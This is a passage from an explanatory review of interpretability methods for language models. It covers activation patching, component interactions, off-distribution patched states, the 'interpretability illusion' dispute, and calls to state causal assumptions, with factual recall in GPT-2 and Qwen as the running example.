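The normal run and the single patches can't distinguish the two mechanisms because both produce the same scores. When a is 1, changing b from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the score under either mechanism. When a is 3, the same change adds 3 under the first mechanism but 9 under the second.

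To see how much single patches can miss, Kadu and colleagues considered every mechanism that is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, this class has 10 dimensions. Single patches through an affine connection determine 7 of them and miss the other 30%. With five components, the class has 56 dimensions, and single patches miss 71.4%. Patching all the components at once, using every combination of four values for each, would determine any mechanism in the class. These percentages describe the class of possible mechanisms, so they don't measure how often a trained model uses one that single patches miss.

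Which terms can stay hidden also depends on how A connects to B. If B's output depends on A's through a normalisation step, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can stay hidden, and none can if the connection is a softmax or a gate. Transformers contain all of these operations, and the affine case is the least favourable one that Kadu and colleagues analysed.

The researchers tested pairs of attention sublayer outputs in trained models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) and kept 185 runs in which the logit difference varied enough to study. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic mechanisms in every run, but they gave weak evidence because g was usually very small at the states they reached. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times larger when the researchers patched both outputs together than when they patched one at a time. In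 180 runs, this ratio was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen cubic terms.

One of the five tasks, naming capitals, resembles factual recall. Joint patching was over ten times more sensitive than single patching in all 25 runs of this task. The median ratios were 2,516 in GPT-2 small and 3,972 in Qwen3.5-9B, the highest of any task. A high ratio shows only that single patches would be poor at detecting an interaction, not that the model has one, and the ratio tends to be highest when A barely affects B. The runs share prompts, and Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data. They did not test feed-forward sublayers.

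Comparing single and joint patching can mislead if the two use different ranges. Kadu and colleagues' single patches went past the replacement output by up to half the distance between it and the normal output. When their joint patches stopped at the replacement output, joint patching seemed less sensitive than single patching to some difference between mechanisms in 105 runs. When the ranges matched, this happened in 9 runs.

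### Measuring the change directly

Detecting an interaction takes two runs that single patching omits. In one, researchers change both components. In the other, they change A but keep B at its normal output. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A outputs u and B outputs v, with 0 standing for a component's normal output. Then

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is the amount by which B's effect changes when A outputs u. In the example above, T is 0 for the first mechanism and 6 for the rival.

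Kadu and colleagues measured T in GPT-2 small on the sentences with two names, using heads that steer attention away from the wrong name as A and heads that copy the right name as B. Across 31 runs, the median size of T was 2.62% of B's typical effect, so B's effect hardly depended on A's output. Individual combinations of outputs deviated more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4%. In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, T stayed within both of the researchers' limits in all eight sentence templates, though they had set those limits after seeing the first results. They could not tell whether T was larger for these heads than for unrelated heads, because most of the values for the unrelated heads were too close to numerical noise.

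This is reassuring for one connection, but Kadu and colleagues fixed B's output, so they left out the main way A influences B, which is by changing where B attends. Their result shows that the later layers nearly add the two outputs together, but it doesn't show that the heads work independently. For factual recall, measuring T for a feed-forward sublayer at "Needle" and an attention head at "downtown" would be more useful.

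Researchers can't easily avoid the extra runs by fitting a model to their single patches. When Kadu and colleagues used a cubic model fitted this way to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 when they assumed that T is zero.

### Interactions with the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare one component with everything else in the model. Restoring a component in a corrupted run measures its effect while the rest is corrupted, and corrupting it in a clean run measures its effect while the rest is clean. The difference is an interaction:

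interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring

In the earlier example of a head with a backup, removing the head lowered the logit difference by 1 and restoring it added 5, so the interaction is −4.

The interaction depends on how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much the rest of the model differs, and how far the later layers depart from an affine function. The interaction is zero if those layers are affine over the relevant range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and compared the rankings. For a grammar task in which the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the sentences with two names, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

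This is another reason to corrupt a factual prompt by substituting a similar subject instead of adding strong noise, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test factual prompts. But very similar prompts can hide components that matter. When the team swapped the names, corrupting heads one at a time no longer ranked any of the four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, among the top 26.

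The interactions can be large. For one of the heads that copy the right name, restoring its output added 2.575 to the logit difference, but corrupting it subtracted only 0.294. Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

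These results are compatible with the small T that Kadu and colleagues found when they changed one earlier head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the input to the whole model, so many more components could affect their result.

An attention sublayer can also interact with the feed-forward sublayer that receives its output. Khemais derived a formula for this interaction and measured it in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, simple addition generally predicted the result less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The last 25 ablations showed no clear threshold below which addition was reliable, although the first 14 had suggested one.

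### States the model never reaches

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Suppose the natural states for one kind of prompt fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual numbers will eventually produce such states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes.

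They found the same problem in practice with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching along learned directions. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural ones than natural states differed from each other. The methods' conclusions can still be right, because the difference can't affect the answer if the later layers don't use the part of the state that has changed.

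An unusual state does matter if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on real prompts. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units in which any positive output means "class A". Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit, while those of class B activate none. They then added the average difference between the classes to a class B example. The network switched to "class A", but only because the third unit became active, which no natural example of either class had caused. An observer who saw only the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced the normal mechanism.

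An unusual state can also appear harmless on the tested prompts but change the answer on others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how far patched states are from natural ones and repeating interventions in different contexts. For methods that learn which directions to patch, they tried a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the difference from natural states without making the patches less accurate. Keeping patched states closer to natural ones makes hidden paths less likely but doesn't rule them out.

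Causal tracing copies a state from one run of the model into another, which creates a combination of states that occurs in neither run. For example, restoring one feed-forward output at "Needle" adds a vector from the clean run to a residual stream corrupted by noise. Replacing the landmark in the prompt with another one, instead of adding noise, still mixes states from two prompts.

### Patching a single direction

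Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which a patch can create its own path to the answer. Instead of replacing a whole output, researchers sometimes replace only the part that lies along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h is the activation on the current prompt and h′ is the one on the other prompt.

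Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third normally determines the output. A patch from an input of 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch succeeds completely, although the network normally uses neither of the first two units to produce its output. The patch works by transferring the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit to the dormant one.

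Feed-forward sublayers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each sublayer has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in one such sublayer, using the sentences with two names. They used gradient descent to find the direction that best switched the model towards the wrong name.

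| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations in the feed-forward sublayer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole sublayer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the sublayer's output eliminated most of the effect. In the same test, the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, still removing 127.5% of the logit difference, which suggests that it represents something the model uses.

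The paper also reports that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one fact edit such as ROME, so an edit can work by activating a dormant path in a sublayer that never stored the fact. This would explain how Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in layers where tracing showed little effect.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effects as facts about how the network represents information, and argue that the test for an illusion also rules out directions that both sides consider legitimate.

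Their example is the third unit of the small copying network. When they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so the unit would count as illusory under the test. But their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for a patch requires, the patch regains its full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the direction that combines the first two units, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe the distinction as artificial there, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

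Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the results from GPT-2. Patching the learned direction in the feed-forward sublayer changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three with an effect this large would be enough to change it. Because many small contributions add up in factual recall, a partial shift seems worth measuring, but it is weaker evidence than a changed answer.

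They also criticise the factual recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply insert the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts, so the experiment is poor evidence about how the model normally recalls facts. The objection matters less for editing, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact.

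A successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts. A simple check is to compare it with a patch of the component's whole output. If patching the whole output has a weak effect, the model may not normally use the direction, although two parts of the output could also be cancelling each other.

### More than one explanation

Even if every patched state were natural, several explanations might fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the network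 under intervention, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

Nobody can list every explanation for a large language model, so the extent of the problem in these models is unknown. It does arise in factual recall, since the early attention effect in Qwen has two possible explanations.

More experiments can still rule out explanations. For example, the head that promoted "basketball" even when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country can't have been using the relation to select a fact. A result is stronger evidence for an explanation when competing explanations don't also predict it.

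### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state what their evidence can and cannot distinguish. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as a lens decoding "Seattle" from a state. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as the average drop in the probability of "Seattle" after an ablation. The highest covers what would have happened on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody carried out. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself justify a claim at the next. They argue that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit alone is responsible.

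They recommend that researchers specify exactly what they want to measure, which interventions they use, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For the Space Needle, researchers might measure how much the probability of "Seattle" falls after mean ablation of the feed-forward output in layer 17 at "Needle". A large fall would be consistent with the sublayer supplying the city, but also with it helping later layers identify the landmark.

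*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how often papers state the assumptions their causal claims require. For activation patching, these include that the patched components account for all the relevant paths, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the chosen measure reflects the behaviour being studied. One person assessed ten papers. None had a dedicated section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a successful test, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim requires, and three more did so in part.

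Two people then assessed 30 papers, reading only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They again recorded no dedicated section in any paper, but this material can't show whether a paper has one. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a test result for stated assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The ten papers are therefore the better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem is across the field.

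Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, explain how the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For factual recall, the following experiments would support the most common claims:

| Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| A state contains readable information about the answer | Decode the state on new prompts and compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones |
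| The model uses that information | Replace the decoded concept and check that the answer changes to match |
| A sublayer's output is enough to restore the answer | Restore it after swapping in a similar subject |
| The answer depends on a sublayer | Ablate it with several kinds of replacement, and compare the loss with controls of the same size and with unrelated prompts |
| A component's effect doesn't depend on another component | Change each component separately and both together, and calculate T |
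| The model normally uses a particular direction | Patch the direction and the whole output, and check that the patched states resemble natural ones |
| A sublayer's weights store the fact | Test the method on facts planted in known weights before applying it to ordinary facts |
| One explanation is better than its rivals | Carry out a new intervention for which the explanations predict different results |
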